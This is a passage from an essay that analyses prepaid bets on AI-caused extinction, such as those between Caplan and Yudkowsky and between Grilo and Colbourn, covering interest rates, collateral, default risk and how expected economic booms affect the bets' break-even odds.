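But Caplan could also have invested in stocks. At the 5% real return that Grilo quotes for global stocks since 1900, $100 grows to about $189 in thirteen years, only $11 less than the $200 Yudkowsky promised. Stocks might do much better or worse than that, whereas the promised amount is fixed. Still, for the bet to match stocks on average, Caplan would need to expect to receive at least 94% of the repayment. One of his readers, Sam, objected that the 5.5% figure left out the risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay.

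Yudkowsky's side of the bet should be compared with what a lender would have charged him. At 6% interest, a $100 loan grows to $213 in thirteen years. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200 adjusted for inflation, which comes to about $276 if prices rise by 2.5% a year. A bank would have had to charge about 8.1% for its loan to cost as much. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 6% with nothing to pay until 2030, the loan would have been the better deal whatever he thought about AI.

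### Whether Colbourn paid too much

The bet between Grilo and Colbourn is a harder test, because the price was much higher and Colbourn, who bet on doom, explained what other credit he could get. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Zach Stein-Perlman said the bet was bad for Colbourn given Colbourn's own views. He argued that, even at a high interest rate, Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about 15,000 after four years. Under the bet he would owe 20,000 plus inflation. Stein-Perlman added that the market for four-year personal loans was already a market for this bet.

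Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him. He had once applied for a mortgage and been turned down because the lenders cared about his income, not his assets. He had no stable income, only a small and irregular amount from renting out a house on Airbnb. He could instead get a loan backed by cryptocurrency, and he already had one from Aave, an automated lending service. Its interest rate was about 10% a year, and he feared that it might rise above 15% over five years.

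Even so, the bet was more expensive than a loan. If Colbourn had borrowed €10,000 for the same 3.67 years, he would have owed about €14,200 at 10% interest, or about €16,700 at 15%. Both are well below €20,000, and neither would have risen with inflation. Stein-Perlman was therefore right about the price, whatever Colbourn's probability of doom.

To take the loan, however, Colbourn would have had to deposit cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, and he could have lost it if its price fell far enough. He also worried that the service might fail while holding his deposit. Grilo asked for no deposit, so part of the bet's extra cost was for borrowing without collateral.

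Stein-Perlman suggested another way to borrow, through investments. Someone with $20,000 in shares could sell them all, give away $10,000, and use the other $10,000 plus $10,000 of borrowed money to buy the shares back. They would still own $20,000 of shares, but would owe $10,000. Colbourn replied that this carried a risk as well as borrowing fees. If the shares fell by half, they would be worth no more than the debt, and the lender would force a sale, leaving the investor with nothing even if the shares later recovered.

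Stein-Perlman also thought that Colbourn could have found a better price from another bettor. The evidence on this is mixed. For nearly a year before the bet, Colbourn had publicly offered on X to repay double after five years, which is about 15% a year. He found one taker, for about $30. But few people may have known of the offer, since Grilo had learned of it only two months before the bet. Competition between the readers who volunteered after Grilo published the terms might have brought the price down.

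Colbourn accepted that he might have been able to borrow more cheaply elsewhere. But he mainly wanted to show that he took the danger seriously, and a private loan would not have shown that.

### Colbourn's own calculation

Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would free him from the repayment. In round numbers, he received €10,000 and had a 50% chance of paying €20,000, so the expected gain was

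10,000 − 0.5 × 20,000 = 0.

Grilo noted that Colbourn put the date by which doom was 50% likely a little after January 2028, which would mean a small expected loss. If the chance of doom by the deadline were 45%, for instance, the expected loss would be €1,000.

The calculation leaves out interest, which makes the bet look worse for Colbourn than it was. If he discounts the repayment at 5% a year, the €20,000 costs him only about €16,700 in today's money. With a 50% chance of having to pay it, he comes out about €1,600 ahead on average. This is why the break-even probability in the table is 40% for an r of 5%, compared with 50% when interest is ignored.

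It also leaves out the alternatives. The same simple sum applied to the 10% loan gives

10,000 − 0.5 × 14,200 = 2,900.

A bet with an expected gain of zero is still a poor choice for someone who can take that loan instead. Colbourn's estimate of a 50% chance of doom makes every form of borrowing look better, including cheaper loans.

The calculation also treats the advance as ordinary income, although Grilo sent it straight to PauseAI. Colbourn thought that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If he would have thought so even knowing that the world would survive, his r was more than 19% a year, and his break-even probability was below 5%. Some of that preference may come from his fear of doom, and including that part in r would count the fear twice. Either way, his acceptance of the bet doesn't show that he put the chance of doom anywhere near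 50%.

He was also confident because he held start-up shares and cryptocurrency, and expected his investments to more than double over the period if the world survived. The advance let him support PauseAI without selling any of them. If he was right about the returns, he would profit from the bet even if the world survived. Stein-Perlman remarked that a person in that position is really betting on high investment returns.

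### Limits on borrowing

The argument that p cancels out assumes that the doom side can borrow as much as they want at a fixed rate, which real lenders don't offer. Andy Jones, replying to Kokotajlo in *How can I bet on short timelines*, thought the problem was leverage, which means using borrowed money to take a larger position than one's own funds allow. Most lenders will lend at most slightly more than the collateral is worth. Jones wrote that lenders see a person without collateral mainly as someone who might not pay them back.

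Companies that want to spend more than they can borrow sell shares, which entitle investors to part of any future profits. A person can't easily do the same. Jones thought the nearest equivalents were venture capital, for people whose beliefs could make money, and charitable funds, for people with a plan to reduce the danger. Charitable funds don't want their money back, but they won't fund someone just for being convinced that AI will arrive soon, without a plan.

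Suppose Alice has borrowed all that her bank will lend. She can't get another $100 from the bank, so she has to compare Ben's $100 with having no extra money. The break-even formula then applies again, with her own r. If her r is 2%, she should accept the terms of the 2017 bet only if she thinks the chance of doom is above 35%.

Grilo concluded from this that a person who expects doom should borrow from banks until the next loan would be no cheaper than the available bets, and then use both. Grilo thought that someone who refuses a worthwhile bet because loans are cheaper should probably be taking out more loans.

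In 2026, Caplan said he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, though he thought anyone who took the view seriously obviously would. Kokotajlo has done a little of this. He left his family's student loans unpaid and financed a car over the longest period he could, despite having the cash to buy it. He also said he would take a $10,000 low-interest loan if getting it took no effort, but he had not tried to find one.

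How much a believer should borrow depends on more than the lender's limit. Suppose a woman has $5 million to spend over fifty years, or $100,000 a year, and comes to think there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. Assume that each doubling of her yearly spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction and that, apart from the risk that the world will end, she has no preference between spending now and later. If she could borrow without interest, she would do best to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and, if she was still alive, about $91,000 a year after that.

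That would mean bringing forward about $400,000, which is roughly what Caplan has in mind. But the more she spends now, the less an extra dollar is worth to her, and the more painful the repayments become. If she had to give up $1.50 later for each extra dollar now, she would spend only a third more per year before the deadline than after it. If she had to give up $2, as in Caplan's own bets, she would bring nothing forward. Caplan's argument is strong against people who are nearly certain of doom, but much weaker against those who give it a 50% chance and can only borrow at high rates.

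### Doom and the death of the bettor

A bettor who is paid in advance can also escape repayment by dying before it is due, even if the world survives. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal imagined an old hedonist who expects to die within a few years and doesn't care what happens to his heirs. He would happily bet on an early end of the world and spend the money, so his willingness to bet would not be evidence that the world will end soon.

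The break-even formula shows how large this effect can be. Let q be the chance that the doom side dies of ordinary causes before the deadline. If death cancels the debt, the chance of repaying falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − q). Under the terms of the 2017 bet, with an r of 2%, a person breaks even at a 35% chance of not having to repay. Someone with a 40% chance of dying within thirteen years should therefore accept even if they see no danger to humanity. Another reader of the 2007 proposal argued that ordinary aging and death would swamp any information about the end of the world because they are so much more common.

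The 2017 bet and Grilo's bet partly address this problem by making heirs responsible for the debt. But someone who doesn't care about their heirs won't mind leaving them a debt. The hundred-year bet with MixedNuts has no such protection, since Yudkowsky's death ends his obligation. Anyone who was an adult in 2012 and expected a normal lifespan could have accepted those terms without any opinion about how long the Earth would last.

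## Spending the advance or keeping it

If the world survives and the person who bet on doom is still alive, they have to repay the money. The advance benefits them only if they spend it before the world ends, but the more they spend, the more likely they are to default.

*Loans are bets on doom* calls the risk of default significant, because someone who expects money to become useless will presumably spend the advance while it still buys something. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal thought that a diehard believer would be "judgment proof", a legal term for someone with nothing a court could take. The believer might give everything to a church or lose it in Las Vegas, then escape the debt through bankruptcy when the world didn't end. Collateral would protect the lender, but the reader thought it would defeat the purpose of the bet, because the believer couldn't use that money before the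 predicted date.

### Locking up the repayment

Suppose Alice has €30,000 in savings. Ben pays her an advance of €10,000, and she will owe him €20,000 if the world survives. To be safe, Ben insists that she put €20,000 into a locked account until the deadline. Leaving interest aside, the money she can use before then is

30,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 = 20,000.

Without the bet, Alice could have used all €30,000. If the world survives, Ben takes the locked €20,000, and she is still €10,000 poorer than if she had refused. This is true whatever the size of her savings, because she always receives €10,000 and gives up €20,000. She should therefore refuse these terms even if she is certain of doom.

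The locked account cancels the benefit of payment in advance. Alice gives up a net €10,000 at the start and doesn't get it back in any outcome. She is in the same position as someone who bets on extinction in the ordinary way and has to put up the stake early.

Ben could settle for less security. If Alice locks up a share s of the repayment, the bet changes the amount she can use before the deadline by

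advance × (1 − sR).

With R = 2, this is positive only if s is less than one half, so the bet is useful to her only if Ben secures less than half of the debt.

Because the locked money earns interest, Alice needs to put aside only enough to grow to €20,000. At 5% a year over the 3.67-year term of Grilo's bet, she would need about €16,700, which is €6,700 more than the advance. At the same rate, Yudkowsky would have had to lock up about $106 to receive $100 in his 2017 bet with Caplan. The doom side gains only if the locked savings grow faster than the yearly return promised to the survival side, which is 21% in Grilo's bet and 5.5% in Caplan's.

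In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that betting on doom can't be good for anyone unless they plan to spend all their money before the debt falls due, or are really betting on high investment returns. He thought people were looking at the size of their bankroll over time when they should have been looking at how much they consume. The table applies this general argument to Alice, again without interest.

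| Alice's plan | Spent before the deadline | Savings at the deadline | After settling, if the world survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet, spends €10,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Bet with €20,000 locked up, spends €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000, plus €20,000 locked | €10,000 |
| Bet with nothing locked up, spends €10,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| No bet, spends everything | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
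| Bet with nothing locked up, spends everything | €40,000 | €0 | Owes €20,000 |

In the first three rows, Alice buys the same things before the deadline, but the bet leaves her €10,000 poorer if the world survives. If she intends to repay Ben out of her savings, she can spend at most €20,000, compared with €30,000 if she doesn't bet. She spends more than she could have without the bet only in the last row, where she can't repay Ben when the debt falls due.

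### Repaying with money that comes later

A LessWrong user argued similarly against prepaid bets in general. The survival side has no reason to expect repayment if the doom side spends the advance, but to be able to repay, the doom side must keep double the original sum unspent until the end of the world. Readers of that post and of an earlier discussion of Yudkowsky's bet suggested several ways to avoid this problem.

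A critic granted that an extra $100 gave Yudkowsky "mere liquidity", meaning ready cash, but argued that it could help him only if he had used up all his other money, because otherwise he would die with savings he never touched. Another participant replied that even unspent savings are useful because they protect people against running out, so the $100 leaves Yudkowsky $100 further from bankruptcy until the deadline. The third row of the table shows this case, with Alice holding €30,000 at the deadline instead of €20,000. The benefit is real, but it matters only if she has an emergency that would have used up the €20,000, and it costs her €10,000 if the world survives.

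Alice could also spend the advance and repay the debt from later earnings. This is easy for a debt of $200, since almost anyone with a job can find that much when it falls due. For larger sums, earnings help her only if they come after the deadline. If she saves part of her salary each year before then, she can't spend that money before the end, so the result is the same as with a locked account.

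This is why one reader proposed a one-year grace period. The bettors would still decide who had won at the deadline, but the doom side would have another year to earn the repayment. Someone else asked how this differed from setting the deadline a year later. Financially, it doesn't, because if the world ended during the extra year, nobody would pay under either arrangement. The extra year still helps Alice if her fears centered on the original date, since she can spend freely until then and start saving once she sees she was wrong. But a year may be too short, because if she can save €500 a month, she will need forty months to save €20,000. The reader who proposed the grace period also conceded that earning money might be hard in the future.

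A house solves the problem better than a salary does. Alice can pledge her home to Ben and go on living in it, so she gives up nothing before the deadline. Colbourn told Grilo that he was willing to pledge his Airbnb house, and he could have kept the rent until the deadline. If the world survived, he could at worst sell the house to pay the debt. Colbourn could not borrow more cheaply from a bank, though most people with a house to pledge can.

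The bet is therefore most useful to someone who has valuable property, or good prospects of earning money after the deadline, but can't turn either into cash now. Someone with plenty of savings can spend those instead.

### Using the advance to prevent doom

Grilo sent Colbourn's advance straight to PauseAI, so Colbourn couldn't save it. When a reader asked why anyone would accept a bet they could only lose, another answered that Colbourn was using the money to try to prevent the disaster. If the money made the decisive difference, that would be worth far more to him than the repayment.

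If Alice spends €10,000 on a holiday, she enjoys it whether or not doom follows, but giving the money to PauseAI might make doom less likely. Colbourn said this was the main reason the bet was good for him, and that money for PauseAI now was worth much more than twice the amount in 2028.

Stein-Perlman replied that Colbourn would do better to give PauseAI his own money than to lock up twice as much to get someone else to give it. He was right about bets with a locked account. In the first two rows of the table, Alice is better off without the bet even if the €10,000 she spends is a gift to PauseAI.

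Colbourn answered that he planned to hold about half of his money for more than five years anyway, because he thought there was about a 50% chance that the world would last that long. He could use those savings to repay the bet, since he would owe the money only if the world survived. But this doesn't explain why he would promise €20,000 from his savings instead of giving away €10,000 of them. Explaining that also requires his belief that his investments would more than double, or some difficulty in selling them.

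Grilo had a charitable purpose too. He used to give mostly to a fund that supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. Lewis Bollard, who directed grants for farmed animals at the foundation Open Philanthropy, expected the good done by each extra dollar of those grants to fall only slightly, if at all, through January 2028. Grilo could therefore wait for his money, while Colbourn thought PauseAI could not. Two donors who differ this much about urgency can both prefer the exchange, even though neither keeps any of the money.

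Grilo estimated that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations, enough to improve 71,500 chicken-years of life. He got the $8,720 by subtracting the €10,000 advance from the €18,000 he expected back and converting the difference to dollars. But if he had left the €10,000 in his stock fund, it would have grown to about €12,000 by 2028, so his gain over investing the money is closer to €6,000, or about $6,600.

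The gain for PauseAI also depends on what the survival side would otherwise have done with the money. If Grilo had been planning to give PauseAI €10,000 anyway, Colbourn would have promised €20,000 without raising anything extra for it. According to bruce, Colbourn has since said he prefers to make these arrangements with people who wouldn't otherwise donate to PauseAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected money to be useless to him after a point of no return, was less hopeful about what an advance could do. If that point comes five years into a ten-year bet, whoever received the advance has only those five years to use it. A reader asked whether he would still want to spend money on himself and the people he loved if the end came slowly. Kokotajlo answered that he would probably get by, since he was unlikely to have spent all his money by then.

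Kokotajlo also said that he didn't need more money unless someone could offer a great deal of it. He wanted knowledge and capable people to help him, which he doubted he could buy. He suggested instead that people who expected AI to develop more slowly act for five years as though he were right, after which he would act as though they were right. This is a prepaid bet in work instead of money, and he could not put up collateral for the years of work he would owe.

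### Whether sincere believers would borrow heavily

Caplan in effect challenged doomers when he remarked that sincere ones would be borrowing massively. One of his readers agreed, and couldn't understand why doomers weren't betting him much larger sums, since doing so would easily improve the "end times".

The psychologist Paul Bloom similarly suspected that one computer science professor's views about AI had no effect on how he lived. *You can't really bet on doom* recounts that when they met, the professor had just told an audience that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question.

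Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that loans couldn't solve the problem. He wrote that people can't spend borrowed money and still repay it, except for a small amount borrowed against future wages, and that lenders know such borrowers can declare bankruptcy. As far as he knew, no type of loan lets a person benefit substantially from predicting doom. That is a little too strong, since someone willing to go bankrupt if the world survives could enjoy the money first, like Alice in the last row of the table.

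But such a person would have no realistic way to repay the money if they were wrong. When Grilo encouraged people worried about AI to consider loans, one commenter answered that fraud is bad. Jason, the forum member who had advised Grilo and Colbourn on their contract, replied that it isn't fraud to borrow with the intention and ability to repay if the world survives. He saw no shame in leaving a debt unpaid because of extinction. Both had a point, but Jason's defense would rarely cover someone who borrowed massively for pleasure, because they would have spent the money. Caplan's challenge therefore partly tests whether believers would cheat their lenders.

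Another reply is that people should plan for the outcomes in which their plans matter. A reader of *You can't really bet on doom* imagined a 95% chance that the universe would disappear overnight. In the other 5% of cases, people would still want their retirement savings, so it makes sense to keep them. The argument works for an overnight disaster because nobody would have time to spend the savings. It is weaker for a disaster ten years away, since the savings could pay for ten years of better living.

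The essay gives more weight to social pressure. People who make bizarre financial choices can lose the trust of colleagues and friends, and campaigners who want officials to take AI seriously have a special reason to look conventional. Its example is a doomer who proves his sincerity by spending his pension on a farewell tour and a bunker full of weapons, after which the skeptic backs away. Social pressure explains why believers might avoid conspicuous extravagance, but not why they wouldn't take out a larger mortgage that their colleagues would never hear about.

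A bettor can also lose by getting the date wrong. Someone who bets on collapse by 2030 might see rapid economic growth until then, lose the bet, and die when the collapse comes in 2032. A borrower runs the same risk if the debt falls due before the collapse, so a longer loan is safer.

*You can't really bet on doom* also refers to research on people who learn that they are dying. They spend more on medical care and moderately change how they give and invest, but otherwise their financial behavior changes surprisingly little. Few people would conclude that these patients don't believe their doctors. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because dying people may be too ill to enjoy spending and often want to leave something to their families, whereas extinction would leave no heirs.

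Caplan's challenge also assumes that believers want to enjoy themselves. Many would rather spend money on reducing the danger, and some do. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, Colbourn announced that he had donated $180,000 to PauseAI's US and global organizations, far more than all the advances he has received in the known bets.

*Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes a couple who had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings to donate 81%. The writer gives about a 10% chance to futures so bad that neither the writer nor the readers will be around. The couple had little need to borrow, since their net worth rose 18% after inflation in a year, despite the donations.

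Whether borrowed money would help depends on how much good another donation can do. The commenter who objected to fraud thought there were already too few worthwhile places to give, even if AI was coming soon. This commenter had taken a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on AI risk and had started spending more. Colbourn disagrees about the shortage, arguing that AI safety funders spend far too little on trying to bring about a pause. On his view, a believer who could borrow at a reasonable rate should do so and give the money away, so Caplan's question is harder for Colbourn's allies to answer than for the commenter.

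### How much default the survival side can tolerate

Grilo needed at least 60% of the repayment to match his stock fund, so if he thought Colbourn would pay either everything or nothing, he could have accepted up to a 40% chance of default. If other investments earn i a year, the general rule is

share of the repayment needed = (1 + i)^T / R.

Ben can use this rule to raise his price when he doubts that Alice will pay. If money earns 5% elsewhere, Garett Jones's twelve-year price of $2 with collateral suits a lender who expects to receive 90% of the repayment, and his price of $4 without collateral suits one who expects to receive 45%. But a higher price also increases Alice's debt, which makes her more likely to default. Ben gains nothing from doubling R if doing so halves the share he expects to receive.

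The risk also depends on what the doom side believes. Sam, a reader of Caplan's (2017) bet announcement, argued that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his devotion to the idea that AI threatens humanity. Sam expected Caplan to reassess Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the danger became clearer. The clause about heirs doesn't fully protect Caplan. If Yudkowsky spent everything and died before 2030, his heir would inherit too little to take on the debt, so nobody would owe Caplan the money.

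A commenter named Sasha told Colbourn that someone who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed could rationally spend everything and worry about reputation only if the world survives. Sasha therefore doubted that anyone should accept one of these bets from such a person. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, and that even at 90% he would reject this attitude, because people exploiting shared resources for short-term gain had helped create the danger. He had already said that only "an immoral sociopath" would be indifferent to the disgrace of not paying.

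Grilo also considered a more sympathetic reason Colbourn might default, which was that in January 2028 he might think €20,000 would do more good at PauseAI than in Grilo's hands. Grilo expected the danger to look about the same by then, so he didn't think Colbourn would be much more worried than in 2024. By November 2026, Colbourn was urging Anthropic's staff to quit and writing that the world would probably end with few resources devoted to an international ban on superintelligence. But someone who already put the chance of doom at 60% could have written the same in 2024, so this isn't clear evidence that Grilo was wrong.

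Other people who wanted to bet against Colbourn asked for more protection. One offered between $1,000 and $10,000 if a building or another hard-to-sell asset secured the debt. Colbourn asked whether anyone knew a watertight way to do this with a house, because someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that a court wouldn't enforce the contract. Jason warned that in many places a lender may struggle to force the sale of a borrower's home, and may have to wait until the borrower chooses to sell. So Ben may find it hardest to take the property that Alice can most easily pledge. Colbourn didn't live in the house he offered, so this obstacle wouldn't have applied.

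Escrow, in which a third party holds the money, is simpler for a bet on extinction than for most other bets because the third party doesn't need to judge who won. It just pays Ben on the agreed date if people are still alive. But as with the locked account, Alice gains nothing if the escrow holds the full repayment. Colbourn also pointed out that the bettors would have to trust whoever held the money.

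He had similar doubts about smart contracts, programs that hold a deposit of cryptocurrency and release it automatically. The deposit would have to cover the debt even after a steep fall in the cryptocurrency's price. If its price might fall by half, a debt of €20,000 would need a deposit of €40,000. Colbourn would get any surplus back if the world survived, but until the deadline he would have €30,000 less to use, even with the €10,000 advance.

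Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the sums he was betting. He told potential bettors they could publicly attack it if he didn't pay, but acknowledged that strangers had no reason to take his word. Alice can pledge her reputation without giving up any money before the deadline, which is a great advantage over the other safeguards.

How well reputation secures repayment depends on whose opinion the bettor cares about. Grilo and bruce both dealt with Colbourn through a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Colbourn has since written that he no longer considers himself part of the movement because of its support for Anthropic, so he may now care less about being criticized there. But he still campaigns publicly, and his opponents would probably use an unpaid debt against him.

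Grilo accepted the bet without collateral. He trusted Colbourn partly because Colbourn had charitable reasons for making it. He also said that paying PauseAI felt like the large donations he was used to making, which made the agreement easier to justify to his family. If Colbourn defaults, Grilo will have lost the money but still funded a charity, which he would not have done if Colbourn had spent it on himself.

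### The gift deed of 2025

bruce and Colbourn tried to get more legal protection without locking up any money. On March 13, 2025, bruce announced a donation of $5,000 to PauseAI US, which Colbourn had chosen. Separately, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both amounts rise with inflation, and he owes each one only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time.

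Colbourn and bruce arranged this as a conditional gift because people interested in such bets repeatedly encountered doubts about whether a court would enforce them. A deed is a formal document that, in some legal systems, can make a promise binding even if the other person promises nothing in return. Tyrone-Jay Barugh supplied a template, which bruce published for others to adapt. Its wording differs somewhat from what bruce and Colbourn used. bruce warned that the template didn't guarantee enforcement and said it was the easiest option available, not the one most likely to hold up in court.

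The gift deed's population condition is much easier for the doom side to meet than the conditions in the other bets. Caplan would win his bet even if only a few thousand people were left. Under the deed, Colbourn would owe nothing after a disaster that killed nine in ten people, even if he and bruce both survived and he still had the money. NickLaing, a reader who wanted the same arrangement for half the donation, offered to raise the threshold to five billion. He doubted the change would matter much, because a disaster that reduced the population to five billion would probably go on to reduce it to one billion.

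Paying in two parts gives bruce some protection. The first payment returns 62.5% of the donation after sixteen months, and if Colbourn missed it, bruce would have an early warning that the second might not come either. But Colbourn has to find some of the money eighteen months sooner. If doom came in 2027, he would already have repaid $3,125 of the $5,000.

bruce also has less room for default than Grilo. The two payments add up to only one and a half times the donation. At a 5% return elsewhere, bruce would need to expect about 74% of the promised money for the arrangement to match an ordinary investment, compared with Grilo's 60%. bruce acknowledged that the odds were less favorable than Grilo's, but still considered them better than a personal best guess of the danger would require.

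bruce suggested that future agreements could specify the value of a number of shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, instead of a sum of money. The survival side would then keep pace with the stock market, while the doom side would owe more if shares did well. bruce didn't know how this would affect enforcement.

More than eight billion people were alive in July 2026, so the first payment fell due. There seems to be no public record of whether Colbourn made it. His forum comments up to early November 2026 discuss Anthropic, AI benchmarks and protest groups, but not the deed. The lack of any complaint is weak evidence that he paid, since bruce had encouraged others to copy the arrangement and would have had reason to warn them if Colbourn had not paid. But bruce may have agreed to wait, or preferred to keep a dispute private. Caplan made his own bet with Colbourn three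 months before this payment was due, so he could not yet know whether Colbourn would make it.

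## When people survive but money loses its value

Even if the doom side repays in full, the survival side may hardly need the money by then. In January 2026, Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because AI and robots would produce so much that savings wouldn't matter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

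Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has stopped saving for retirement for the opposite reason. He believes AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). Esposito's *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (2026) reports that he puts the odds of AI ending humanity at over 50% and no longer pays into his 401(k), an American retirement account.

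A prepaid bet doesn't show whether someone who takes $100 now and promises to pay $200 later expects to be dead by then or so rich that $200 will hardly matter. Similarly, someone who saw only Soares's bank statements couldn't tell whether he feared extinction or agreed with Musk.

### How an extra dollar could stop mattering

Musk predicts that AI will surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and that humanoid robots will eventually outnumber people. If machines can do nearly all the work, including building more machines, goods become very cheap to make. Musk expects everyone to have an income that buys whatever they want and, within five years, better medical care than anyone can get today. A person with no savings would then live about as well as a person with a large pension.

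Money can lose value without disappearing. Alice might still pay dollars for a house by the sea, and a court might still make her pay her debts, but an extra dollar would improve her life much less than it does now. The value of money is state-dependent, meaning that a dollar can be worth more to a person in one outcome than in another. After extinction it is worth nothing to anyone, while in a world of abundance it is worth a little, and more to some people than to others.

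### Accepting the bet with no fear of doom

A common way to model this is to assume that a person's satisfaction equals the logarithm of their consumption, meaning what they spend on goods and services in a year. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of satisfaction. An extra dollar adds about 1/c to the satisfaction of someone who consumes c dollars a year, so it adds ten times as much satisfaction for a person living on $50,000 as for one living on $500,000.

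Suppose Alice consumes c0 now and expects to consume cT at the deadline if the world survives, both measured in today's prices. Each dollar of the advance adds 1/c0 to her satisfaction. Repaying R dollars later costs her R/cT, and the chance of having to do so is 1 − p. If the sums are small compared with her income and she has no other reason to prefer money now, she should accept when

(1 − p) × R × (c0/cT) ≤ 1.

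The break-even probability is therefore 1 − (cT/c0)/R, which is the earlier formula with growth in consumption in place of interest. If her consumption grows by 2% a year for thirteen years, she breaks even on the terms of the 2017 bet at about 35%, as she did with an r of 2%.

| Consumption at the deadline, compared with now | Break-even probability when R = 2 | R at which a bettor who rules out doom breaks even |
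|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 0.5 |
| The same | 50% | 1 |
| One and a half times | 25% | 1.5 |
| Double | 0% | 2 |
| Ten times | Below zero | 10 |

If Alice is sure that her consumption will grow tenfold, the left side of the condition is 0.2 even when p is zero. She should take Ben's $100 even though she sees no danger, and would still take it if he asked for $900 back.

Few people are certain of a boom, so a more realistic Alice gives some probability to each of three outcomes. Let p be her probability of doom and b her probability of a tenfold boom, and suppose that otherwise her consumption stays the same. With R = 2, she should accept when

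p + 0.9b ≥ 0.5.

She satisfies this if she gives doom a 50% chance and a boom none, but also if she gives doom a 5% chance and a boom 50%. Ben therefore cannot tell from her response to the bet whether she expects a catastrophe or is almost as hopeful as Musk.

Using Alice's average expected consumption in the formula would be a mistake. If she rules out doom and gives a boom a 50% chance, she should narrowly refuse the bet, because half the time there is no boom, and repaying $200 then hurts her as much as it would today. But her average expected consumption is five and a half times what she consumes now, which would make the bet seem very attractive.

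A boom would also make a bank loan easier to repay, so the probability of a boom, like the probability of doom, doesn't help Alice choose between taking Ben's money and taking a bank loan.

### The survival side's mirror image

Ben's condition is the same with the inequality reversed. He gives up a dollar while he consumes c0 and gets R dollars back when he consumes cT, so if he would otherwise spend the money, he should accept when

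(1 − p) × R × (c0/cT) ≥ 1.

If Ben expects his consumption to grow tenfold, he should refuse any R below 10, even if he thinks doom is impossible. He would give up money while he is relatively poor and get it back when he is rich. An enthusiast who agrees with Musk about abundance therefore has a good reason not to bet against doomers on the usual terms. His refusal wouldn't show that he secretly shares their fears.

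Caplan suits the survival side better because he expects neither extreme. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. His acceptance of the 2017 bet fits equally well with this view and with his confidence that humanity will survive.

Two people who both expect a boom could still bet on doom if they agreed on a larger repayment. With tenfold growth and an R of 20, the break-even probability returns to 50%. But if the boom never came, Alice would owe $2,000 for every $100 she had received.

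They could avoid this by having the debt rise with average consumption. Alice would owe $200 if people consumed as much as before and $2,000 if they consumed ten times as much. If her own consumption followed the average, she would break even at a 50% chance of doom, no matter how likely she thought a boom was. bruce's suggestion of specifying the repayment as a number of shares would partly achieve this, but share prices and consumption don't always rise together.

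The logarithm describes people who spend the money on themselves, but Grilo and Colbourn care about how much good a donation would do in 2028. If other donors became ten times richer and gave ten times as much to the same charities, Grilo's €20,000 would probably do less good, and his own standard of living would have little effect on that.

### Yudkowsky's clause for a good outcome

In the 2007 discussion of his gold proposal, Yudkowsky wanted the debt to be cancelled after a "Friendly intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself and turns out well for humanity. The debt would lapse even if markets kept working. When other participants asked why he would worry about repaying money in such a world, he answered that he wanted the market to estimate when an upheaval would come, whether good or bad.

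If every boom counted as a good outcome, the clause would change Alice's condition from p + 0.9b ≥ 0.5 to p + b ≥ 0.5. The change is small because repaying $200 would hardly hurt her after a tenfold boom. The clause suits someone who wants to know when ordinary life will end, but it is a poor way to learn whether humanity will die, because the doom side gains from a boom as well as from extinction.

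In Yudkowsky's later bets, a good outcome can cancel his debt to MixedNuts but not his debt to Caplan. Under the bet with Caplan, Yudkowsky wins if the world ends and loses if there is a boom. Expecting either outcome could still be a reason for him to accept the bet, since a boom would make the $200 easier to pay.

### Adjusting for inflation when prices go wild

Most of the prepaid bets adjust the repayment for inflation so that it buys a fixed quantity of goods. This works well when prices rise by a few percent a year, but a boom creates two difficulties.

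The first arises if prices collapse. Suppose everything costs a tenth as much in 2030 as it did in 2017, while people earn the same number of dollars. Yudkowsky would then owe Caplan only $20. That would buy what $200 bought in 2017, as intended, but $20 would be a much smaller share of either man's income than $200 was. Without the adjustment, Yudkowsky would owe $200, the same share of his income as before. In such a boom, the inflation clause makes the bet cheaper for the doom side.

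The second difficulty is that some prices may fall while others rise. Robots might make furniture almost free while rich buyers bid up the price of land. Suppose a household spends half its money on manufactured goods and half on land, both before and after the boom. Manufactured goods fall to a tenth of their old price, and land rises to ten times its own.

The household's old purchases now cost about five times as much, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05. A $200 debt adjusted by this measure becomes $1,010. But the household now buys far more manufactured goods and far less land, and its new purchases cost only about a fifth of what they would have at the old prices. By that measure, the debt is about $40. A third method takes the geometric mean of the two price changes, √(0.1 × 10) = 1, and leaves the debt at $200. Statisticians use all three methods, which give similar answers in ordinary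 years.

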